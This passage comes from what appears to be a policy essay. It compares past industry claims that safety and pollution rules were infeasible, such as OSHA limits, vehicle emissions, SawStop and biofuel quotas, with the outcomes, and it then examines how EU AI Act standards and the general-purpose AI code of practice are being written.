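In April 1973 the EPA granted the year's delay but set interim standards, which were stricter in California. Carmakers met them mainly by fitting most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record reports that the converters had already achieved 83% of the final goal. By that time Honda, then a minor carmaker, had shown the EPA an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, though in a much smaller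 car than Detroit usually built.

By early 1975 the deadlines for the last emission cuts had slipped to 1977 for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons and 1978 for nitrogen oxides, and the carmakers wanted more time. Officials had also begun to worry that catalytic converters gave off sulphuric acid mist. In June 1975 President Ford proposed keeping the existing standards until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). Congress set deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. New cars did not meet the original nitrogen oxide limit until the 1990s.

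The carmakers were probably right that they could not meet every limit on all their models by the original date, but wrong if they meant that large emissions cuts were impossible. It is hard to say how much of the delay they needed, because each postponement also gave them less reason to hurry. Calling the 1970 standards simply "feasible" or "infeasible" would have been misleading, since most of the reduction was possible by 1975 and nearly all of it by 1981.

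### What the systematic studies found

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often industry is right, because people remember the ones where industry was embarrassingly wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules issued between 1974 and 1989, using published case studies for three and commissioned research for the other five. Industry representatives had called six of the eight unworkable, with varying force. The table shows those six, with OSHA's forecasts for all but vinyl chloride.

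| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | About $1 billion in total (OSHA's consultant) | $228–278 million | Full compliance in 18 months |
| Cotton dust, textile mills (1978) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills complied, largely by modernising |
| Lead, secondary smelters (1978) | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Most plants still far above the limit in 1994 |
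| Ethylene oxide, hospitals (1984) | $24 million a year | Somewhat higher | Most hospitals complied within 18 months |
| Formaldehyde, metal foundries (1987) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Most foundries changed their resins |
| Grain dust, elevators and mills (1987) | $41–69 million a year | Not enough data | Few if any closures |

Industry was wrong about five of the six. The exception is the same lead standard that the D.C. Circuit had upheld as feasible. Secondary smelters recover lead from scrap, chiefly old car batteries. In 1994 most had not met even the old limit of 200 micrograms, let alone the new limit of 50. OSHA had counted on new smelting technology, but the only American smelter to use the leading process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead had also collapsed. The smelters relied instead on respirators, protective clothing and hygiene, and lead levels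 in workers' blood did fall markedly. OSHA enforced the rule leniently, so nobody knows whether stricter enforcement would have produced better equipment.

These cost comparisons can be misleading. The smelters spent less than a seventh of what OSHA had estimated, but they had not bought most of the equipment, so their low spending doesn't show that OSHA exaggerated the burden.

One of the two rules missing from the table matters for AI audits because it relied on independent certifiers. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use an electronic sensor to trigger power presses if an independent organisation certified the equipment. Factories in Western Europe already used the sensors, and OSHA expected them to save American industry $182 million a year. Almost no American factory adopted them, because no organisation wanted to certify them for what looked like small fees and a large risk of being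 sued. Neither OSHA nor most of the companies and experts who commented on the rule foresaw this.

The same review also examines stricter options that OSHA rejected as infeasible, which is rarely done. Some participants wanted a cotton dust limit of 100 micrograms for yarn making, half the limit that OSHA chose. Research several years later found no new equipment that would have made it widely achievable, so OSHA was right to reject it. For ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, a federal research institute had recommended 0.1 ppm, but OSHA chose 1 ppm because instruments could not reliably measure much lower levels. Scientists had solved that problem by 1986 or 1987, two or three years after the rule, and about three quarters of hospitals had meanwhile voluntarily gone well below 1 ppm. Stricter limits on grain dust were never fully assessed, because the White House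 budget office and the industry pressed OSHA to stop considering them.

The eight rules were not a random sample, and an unusual share of them were costly and controversial. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that this makes its findings stronger, because compliance with such rules should have been hardest. That is fair, but OSHA had decided to issue all eight, so the sample excludes any proposals it dropped.

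A larger study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules from OSHA, the EPA and some other regulators. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. The rest were either about right or impossible to judge. An earlier version with the same title (1999), which covered 25 rules, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

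These numbers describe the regulators' forecasts. The study left out industry's forecasts because companies may overstate costs for strategic reasons. It therefore cannot show how often industry was right, although people often cite it as if it did.

It also contains a result that weakens the popular story. A rule's total cost depends on the cost of removing each unit of pollution and on how many units companies remove. For the EPA and OSHA rules in the earlier version, regulators overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. Their errors were mostly about quantity, because there was sometimes less pollution to remove than they thought and companies sometimes did not comply. OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens cost far less in total than expected, even though each unit of reduction cost more, because many plants did not comply. In such cases, the lower total cost came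 with a smaller reduction in pollution.

Innovation still explains much of why cost forecasts are too high. When analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, there was no commercial way to make the substitute that chemists found for the main refrigerant in car air conditioners. Forecasts also tend to be too high for procedural reasons. Companies complain loudly if a regulator's estimate is too low but have no reason to complain if it is too high. Regulators often soften a rule at the last minute without revising its estimated cost, and much of their data comes from the industry.

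Evidence on industry's own forecasts is thinner. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 study by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the EPA's forecasts of pollution-control investment ranged from 26% below to 156% above what companies reported spending. Industry's overestimates were "somewhat larger". The gap was wider for sulphur dioxide from power plants. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton traded for about $150. Part of that fall was luck, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. Still, incentives probably matter. Public works are notorious for cost overruns, and the people who estimate their cost usually want the project to go ahead.

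Overestimating the cost of most rules does not prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose nine rules each cost $80 million and a tenth costs $280 million, for an average of $100 million. An analyst who forecast $100 million for each would be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Compliance costs may well follow this pattern, with most rules costing somewhat less than forecast and a few costing far more.

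Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, re-examined the evidence with stricter standards. They call the older reviews' conclusion about overestimates "largely suggestive", because those reviews covered few rules, often the same ones, and relied partly on rough or unpublished figures. They examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules, but only a few of the studies had evidence on a rule's total cost. Their firmest finding is that companies complied with 10 of the 13 rules in a different way from the one the EPA had expected. Water suppliers, for instance, removed arsenic with an iron-based material that was still in pilot trials when the EPA wrote the rule. People who screen measures for feasibility usually judge them by methods that are already known, so they will often assess a different method from the one companies would end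 up using.

### Objections that proved sound

From 1975, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, required heavy trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour within a set distance without locking their wheels, which in practice meant fitting electronic antilock brakes. Truck makers and operators objected that the electronics were unreliable, and trucks on the road had brake failures. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down those parts of the standard as neither reasonable nor practicable at the time, because trucks with faulty antilock systems could be more dangerous than trucks without them. Antilock brakes were still a good idea, and after a trial on about 200 working trucks, NHTSA introduced a new antilock requirement that applied to new truck tractors from 1997.

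California made a similar mistake about timing in 1990, when it required 2% of the cars that the seven largest carmakers offered in the state in 1998 to be zero-emission. The share was to rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery cars could qualify, and the carmakers said that no battery would be good and cheap enough by 1998. An independent panel of battery experts, appointed by the state, largely agreed in 1995. The next year California dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002, and it later weakened the one for 2003. The carmakers were right about 1998, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the quotas could never be met. By 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission.

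The same 1990 programme included tougher exhaust limits for ordinary cars. Manufacturers met those limits at a slightly lower cost than the state had forecast, according to evidence that Harrington and colleagues collected. The industry opposed both parts of the programme, so regulators could not have used its opposition to predict which one would work.

The American quotas for cellulosic biofuel, a motor fuel made from plant waste and grasses, went worse. In 2007 Congress ordered fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion by 2022. The EPA could lower the quota if production fell short, and it cut the 2012 figure to under 9 million gallons. Producers made about 20,000 gallons. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit threw out the 2012 quota because the EPA had set it to encourage the industry, when the law called for a neutral forecast. For 2022 the EPA required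 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original target, and most of that was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the EPA had decided to count toward the quota.

The oil refiners had to meet the quota with fuel they did not make, and if other companies failed to learn how to produce it, the refiners paid. PVC makers controlled their own pipes and reactors and could meet their limit by any method that worked. The foundries and textile mills were in the same position. Industry seems to have been right most often when compliance depended on a particular invention or on another company's product, as with the batteries, the biofuel and the new lead-smelting process. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the carmakers of the 1970s fit it only partly, since they needed oil companies to supply unleaded petrol that would not ruin the converters.

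### The measures that nobody tried

We can't estimate from this evidence how often infeasibility claims are true, because measures that really are infeasible seldom become law. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the record.

| | Objection sound | Objection unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials impose the measure anyway | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Officials drop the measure | 54 | 16 | 70 |
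| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In a hypothetical case, industry calls 100 safety measures infeasible and is right about 60 of them. Officials drop 70 of the measures, including 16 that would have worked, and the other 30 become law. A historian who studied only those 30 would find industry wrong in 24 cases, or 80%, and would miss the 16 workable measures that were dropped, which are the losses that a critic of feasibility screens cares about. A high error rate among imposed rules is therefore not enough to tell whether a screen loses many good measures or almost none.

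The choice of what to study also introduces bias. Researchers study what they have data on, which is often power plants. Harrington and colleagues noted that 8 of their 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of regulation. Regulators had overestimated the cost of 7 of those 8.

A dropped measure is sometimes tried anyway. Some hospitals kept ethylene oxide far below the limit because they feared lawsuits. One company sold table saws that stop when they touch skin while its competitors resisted a mandate. Such trials are more likely for measures that a willing firm can adopt alone, so they provide little evidence about measures that work only if everyone adopts them.

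### How far the record applies to AI

The comparison with pollution works best for AI measures that are definite tasks, such as reporting incidents or giving outside testers 20 business days with a model. A developer controls whether it does these things, and anyone can check. The largest developers are also far richer than the lead smelters were, so it is harder to believe that compliance would ruin them. For such measures, the history of workplace rules is a reason to discount, but not ignore, a developer's warning that compliance would be unbearable.

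The comparison with past industry claims works much less well when nobody knows whether the safeguard reduces the danger. An inspector could measure vinyl chloride in a plant's air and check that it was below 1 ppm, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help with a serious attack or deceive its users. A developer could carry out every required test and still release a dangerous model. A developer who calls a safeguard infeasible may also mean that it would be easy to do but would not help, and studies of forecast costs are irrelevant to that objection.

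The benefits of pollution rules were sometimes overestimated too. For its vehicle inspection programme in the 1990s, the EPA only slightly underestimated what repairs would cost but dramatically overestimated how much they would cut emissions. Reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that benefits were overestimated by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, roughly right for six and underestimated for six, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Forecasts of what an AI safeguard will achieve are likely to be worse, because scientists at least know how to measure these pollutants.

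A rule that demanded a result, such as proof that a model will not deceive its users, would be more like the 0.1 ppm limit for ethylene oxide, which OSHA rejected because nobody could verify it. Verification became possible within three years because scientists set out to make it so. We can't tell from the pollution record whether the highest levels of AI audit, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible, will become feasible in the same way or remain infeasible, as the cellulosic biofuel targets did.

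Congress gave carmakers about five years, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a safeguard may be out of date before anyone has made it reliable. A strict national rule might also move some AI development abroad. Early signs suggested that the EPA's 1993 rule on coke ovens had added to a rise in imported coke.

The judges in the car case preferred to risk the less harmful mistake, which in that case was allowing a year's delay. An official who expects advanced AI to cause irreversible harm could use the same reasoning to refuse a delay. But the truck brakes show that a safeguard that fails in use can leave people worse off than no safeguard. NHTSA eventually tried the brakes on a couple of hundred trucks before requiring them on all trucks, and a regulator could do much the same with an unproven AI safeguard.

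## Standards written by industry committees

The American limits on pollution and workplace hazards came from public agencies, which could overrule a company that called a limit impossible. The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to a committee that includes many company employees. For example, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't define "acceptable". CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that produce European technical standards, are turning requirements like this into instructions engineers can follow.

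Their AI standards cover high-risk uses, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. Companies influence almost every stage of writing the standards, but the Commission has a say at the beginning and the end.

### From request to draft

The process starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard. It first requested AI standards in May 2023 and amended that request in 2025. A strict measure can be lost at this stage because the Commission doesn't ask for it. The Commission's choice of who writes the standards also matters. It left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. This account comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

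CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which has five working groups. Experts in these groups speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper compliance will be for the company. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. So a strict clause may be missing because nobody who wanted it had time to draft it.

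In other cases, the group starts from an international standard. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under development in late 2024 closely resembled ones from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies. International AI standards also contain many recommendations, which a firm may ignore. Only requirements count towards compliance with the AI Act, so JTC 21 has to add requirements or make the existing wording stricter, and opponents can object to each change.

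### What consensus does to a strict clause

The working groups decide by consensus, which means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, even if not everybody agrees. Each group's convenor judges when the group has reached consensus.

Suppose a draft clause says that a hiring program's error rate for any group of applicants may exceed the average by at most 2 percentage points. Seven of the committee's ten experts support the clause, two would prefer a limit of 5, and the last works for a company whose product exceeds the average by 8. A majority vote would keep the limit at 2. If the committee needed consensus, it could raise the limit to 8, or it could drop the number and require each provider to "set and document an appropriate threshold", which everyone can accept. The last expert's company could then comply by documenting a threshold of 8.

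The example is invented, but people on the committee describe something similar. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify a process more than an outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. He also said that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Sometimes they have good reasons. A limit that suits a hiring program may make no sense for a system that controls a power grid, and researchers disagree about how to measure fairness. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris have observed that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. A committee may therefore write a vague clause simply because nobody knows the right number.

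Consensus also gives people who want strict rules a veto. A trade union's expert can refuse to accept "appropriate threshold", just as a company's expert can refuse to accept the 2. Who gives way will depend on who loses more if there is no standard, much as a developer's offer to a regulator depends on the backstop.

### National votes

A finished draft goes out for an "enquiry", in which national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR vote on it and send comments. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry for the first AI standard ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 outside organisations with partner or liaison status could also comment. EU law gives groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses a right to take part in standard setting, with some public funding, but they have no vote.

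The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip that vote if the enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with the comments in the standard's next version. Skipping the vote removes one chance to vote down a strict clause, but somebody who spots a weak clause during the enquiry may have to wait years for a correction. The first AI standard went to a formal vote anyway, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

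Large companies have an advantage in these votes because they can join the national body of every country where they have a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced nearly the same opinion, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has limited power because they must present the position that the national committee agreed on, but they usually helped to form that position. More than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees came from industry. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

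### The Commission's assessment

The Commission reviews finished standards and cites those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A provider can comply another way but then has to show that its method works. Most will probably follow the standard and do little beyond it.

The European Commission described its review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers who neither vote nor draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all the draft AI standards against a list of criteria, and they plan to use the same list for the final review. The criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce the tests,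 and whether the requirements apply to the product, not just to the firm's competence. A clause telling each provider to choose an "appropriate threshold" ought to have trouble passing.

The Commission can't rewrite the technical content, however. If a standard is mediocre, the Commission can send comments, refuse to cite it, or write its own "common specifications" to replace it. Its position is roughly that of the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, except that officials who attend the meetings can complain before the text is final. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object after a standard is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

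### What a late standard costs, and whom

JTC 21 missed its deadlines, which a timeline published by the Council of the EU gives as April 2025 and August 2026. The Act's high-risk obligations were also due to start in August 2026. In its February reply, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but had no plans for common specifications.

In June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The first date is sixteen months later than planned.

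The committee's delay therefore did very little harm to companies that disliked the obligations. The Commission could have threatened to write the rules itself if JTC 21 was late, and objectors would then have risked stricter rules. Instead, the law was delayed. Some of the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work to keep it at the global level. They had no proof, and there are innocent explanations, including the difficulty of the subject. Many companies also want the standards soon, because without them they have to guess what compliance means, which is hardest for small firms.

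One standard has now gone through the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard for quality management, meaning the procedures and records a provider uses to keep its systems within the law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Several others were still being developed when their catalogue entries and drafts appeared. The dates below come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

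| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026, applicable since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for enquiry in May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Sent for enquiry in May 2026, publication forecast for May 2027 |

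The new dates leave little time. The first standard took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard is adopted at the end of May 2027 and its citation takes as long, providers will have another three months to apply it before the first obligations start. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law is meant to make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation.

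### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else attends or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify members by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or were named in others' posts about it. It added a few from conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

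| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. A few multinationals had several people each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, for example, each had four current employees.

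The count has weaknesses, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory admits. It relies on what people write about themselves, and the investigators could not confirm every name. The Commission told them the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, then 57 were missing from the list, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 39% (if none of the 57 belonged to that group) to 68% (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that people from industry were more likely to mention the committee online. That may be right, but consultants who sell advice on AI standards have good reason to advertise that they help write them.

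The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards (European Commission, 2025). A year later it told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics, but cited a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

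Much of the disagreement may be about consultants. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independents, both figures could be roughly right. People employed directly by companies make up only 38% in Corporate Europe Observatory's own data. The group counted consultants with industry because they don't have to say publicly who pays them, and because its sources said that some work for large technology companies. That suspicion is reasonable, but a consultant could just as well be working for a hospital, and the public can't tell which while the affiliations stay secret.

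The headcount also doesn't reflect all the power each side has. An organisation for small businesses runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But a multinational can pay someone to follow the committee full time, while one non-profit expert needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

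### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that because harmonised standards have legal effect, the Commission should ensure that the public can see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations, declarations of interest and minutes.

The Commission replied by pointing to the observers and the final review. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of those companies' technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning people with conflicts, but not to having them declare those conflicts. The Commission also argued against publishing drafts and minutes, saying that they have no legal effect and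 that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in an annex to the reply. They wrote that anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, and that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. They also confirmed that working documents should stay within the bodies involved in the work.

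In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee but that the lack of transparency remained a problem (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it did not say whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

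Anjinho closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she reached this finding because the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

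Both sides can cite the Ombudsman's decision, but it doesn't settle whether companies have weakened the standards. The Ombudsman examined only whether the Commission had done its job. An outsider would need the successive drafts and the objections to them to find out whether a strict clause was dropped, and those documents remain confidential.

### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

One known dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an existing ISO and IEC standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make it the AI Act's standard for quality management. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

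In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" meant risk to the organisation, while in the Act it meant risks to people's health, safety and rights. According to the same expert, the international definition could have let a company balance harm to people's rights against its own profit. Other members of JTC 21 resisted, and the committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and keep only what fitted. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. The result was the separate standard that the Commission cited in October 2026.

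So a proposal that suited large companies failed even though they were well represented on the committee, but the argument held up the work on quality management for more than a year. According to the expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it under the Act. The two committees had overlapping members and worked on the same subject, but only JTC 21 had to satisfy a law and a regulator who might reject its work. JTC 21 also has more members from outside industry, so the regulator may not be the only reason the proposal failed. We only know about this dispute because participants talked about it. Gardhouse and colleagues still worry that industry's part in standard setting could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

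### The saw that stops for a finger

For two decades, one company sold a disputed safeguard for American table saws that an industry committee had left out of its voluntary standard, so we can check whether it would have worked.

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, built a saw that sends a weak electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger that touches the blade changes the signal. A spring then pushes a block of aluminium into the teeth and stops the blade in about five thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets only a small cut. The stop ruins the block and often the blade, which together can cost $100 or more to replace.

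Gass offered licences to the big manufacturers, but none took one. He and his partners founded SawStop, which began selling saws in 2004. In 2003 they had also asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator of household products, to make such a system compulsory. Roughly 30,000 Americans a year were going to hospital with blade injuries from table saws, including several thousand amputations.

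The manufacturers objected that the brake would make cheap saws unaffordable, that damp wood could set it off and that users might become careless. They also pointed out that Gass held the patents, so a mandate would force every competitor to pay him or find a way round them. They preferred better blade guards, and the voluntary standard, UL 987, soon required a new guard design. The panel responsible for the standard later failed to reach consensus on a proposal to require finger detection.

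That vote mattered because American law requires the safety commission to rely on a voluntary standard if it reduces the risk adequately and most firms follow it. A committee can therefore hold off a stricter public rule by adopting a milder voluntary standard that looks adequate. The commission's staff studied injuries from 2004 to 2015, a period that included the switch to the new guards, and found no discernible change. Many users take the guard off because it gets in the way.

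The rulemaking was slow. The commission voted in 2006 to go ahead but lost its quorum within days. It published a first notice in 2011 and a proposed rule in 2017. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at a set speed. The commission estimated net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. It revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025.

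The brake was technically feasible, since customers could buy saws that had one. In 2016 Bosch released a saw that detected skin and pulled the blade away without destroying it. The objection to the price was partly right. SawStop's cheapest model cost about $900 in 2024, while a basic saw without the brake cost less than $200. Mass production would have narrowed the gap, but the commission's own staff expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price. Manufacturers also had little to gain from the brake, because injured users and their insurers pay for most of the harm. Their incentive to add it grew slightly in 2010, when a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw that lacked the technology.

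The best objection was about patents. SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which in 2017 barred imports of the Bosch saw for infringing SawStop's patents. A mandate at that point could have given one company a near monopoly, the kind of regulation Stigler warned about. But a regulator could have dealt with this by making fair licences a condition of the rule, or by timing the rule for when the patents expired. By 2024 the earliest patents had expired, and SawStop promised to give up an important remaining one if the rule took effect. The manufacturers' trade association stayed opposed, arguing that SawStop still held many others. It is hard to say how much of the opposition was about patents. SawStop had sued the manufacturers, alleging that they agreed not to license the brake, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the claim came too late, so no jury heard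 the evidence.

The end of the rulemaking is weak evidence about who was right. It came after President Trump had removed the commission's three Democratic members, and the remaining Republicans had long opposed the rule.

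## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Thirteen experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025. The European Commission published three drafts as well as the final text, so anyone can trace what happened to a strict clause from the first draft. Outsiders can't tell which strict clauses JTC 21 dropped, because it keeps its working drafts confidential.

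The code is the closest thing AI policy has to a natural experiment, but it has no control group. While the experts were revising it, developers and campaigners lobbied them from opposite sides, the US government criticized the code, and the Commission shifted its focus to competitiveness. So if a clause got weaker after a developer objected to it, the objection may not be the reason.

### Its place in the law

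The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models *with systemic risk*, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets out these additional duties in four short points, and the code describes one way to fulfil them.

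Developers don't have to sign the code. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, and regulators may examine it more closely. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

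The code is a form of co-regulation. It needed approval from the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* records that both approved it in August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission could write common rules binding every provider if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

### Who wrote it, and who met the writers

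Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, rather than the developers, wrote the code. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, chose them for their expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interests in the field. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission credits these experts with the text and more than 1,000 stakeholders with contributing to it. The experts received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

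Developers also got meetings with the chairs that other participants did not. According to the European Commission, the first workshop for model providers took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The fullest account of these workshops is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, both of which campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. By their count, about 350 of the participating organisations could not attend the provider workshops, and fifteen of the invited firms, almost half, were American.

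The other participants had working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they liked, and officials usually considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

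In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of overly prescriptive rules and described members of civil society as leading the working groups. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one. But a developer that meets the drafters separately can explain in detail why a measure won't work, and no one else present has a reason to contradict it.

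Separate meetings are defensible, since developers won't discuss their security in front of hundreds of strangers. The drafters could still have published the developers' claims about feasibility, with the secrets removed, so that independent engineers could check them. The Commission said the AI Office was making these discussions transparent, but the campaigners' sources said participants never received the promised minutes.

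Two later complaints also concerned access. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the Commission's choice of consultants to the European Ombudsman. The consultants, who had business ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers, helped to organise the process and, according to insiders, summarised written comments for the drafters. Those ties do not show that anyone slanted a summary. Near the end of the process, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

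### Five measures in four texts

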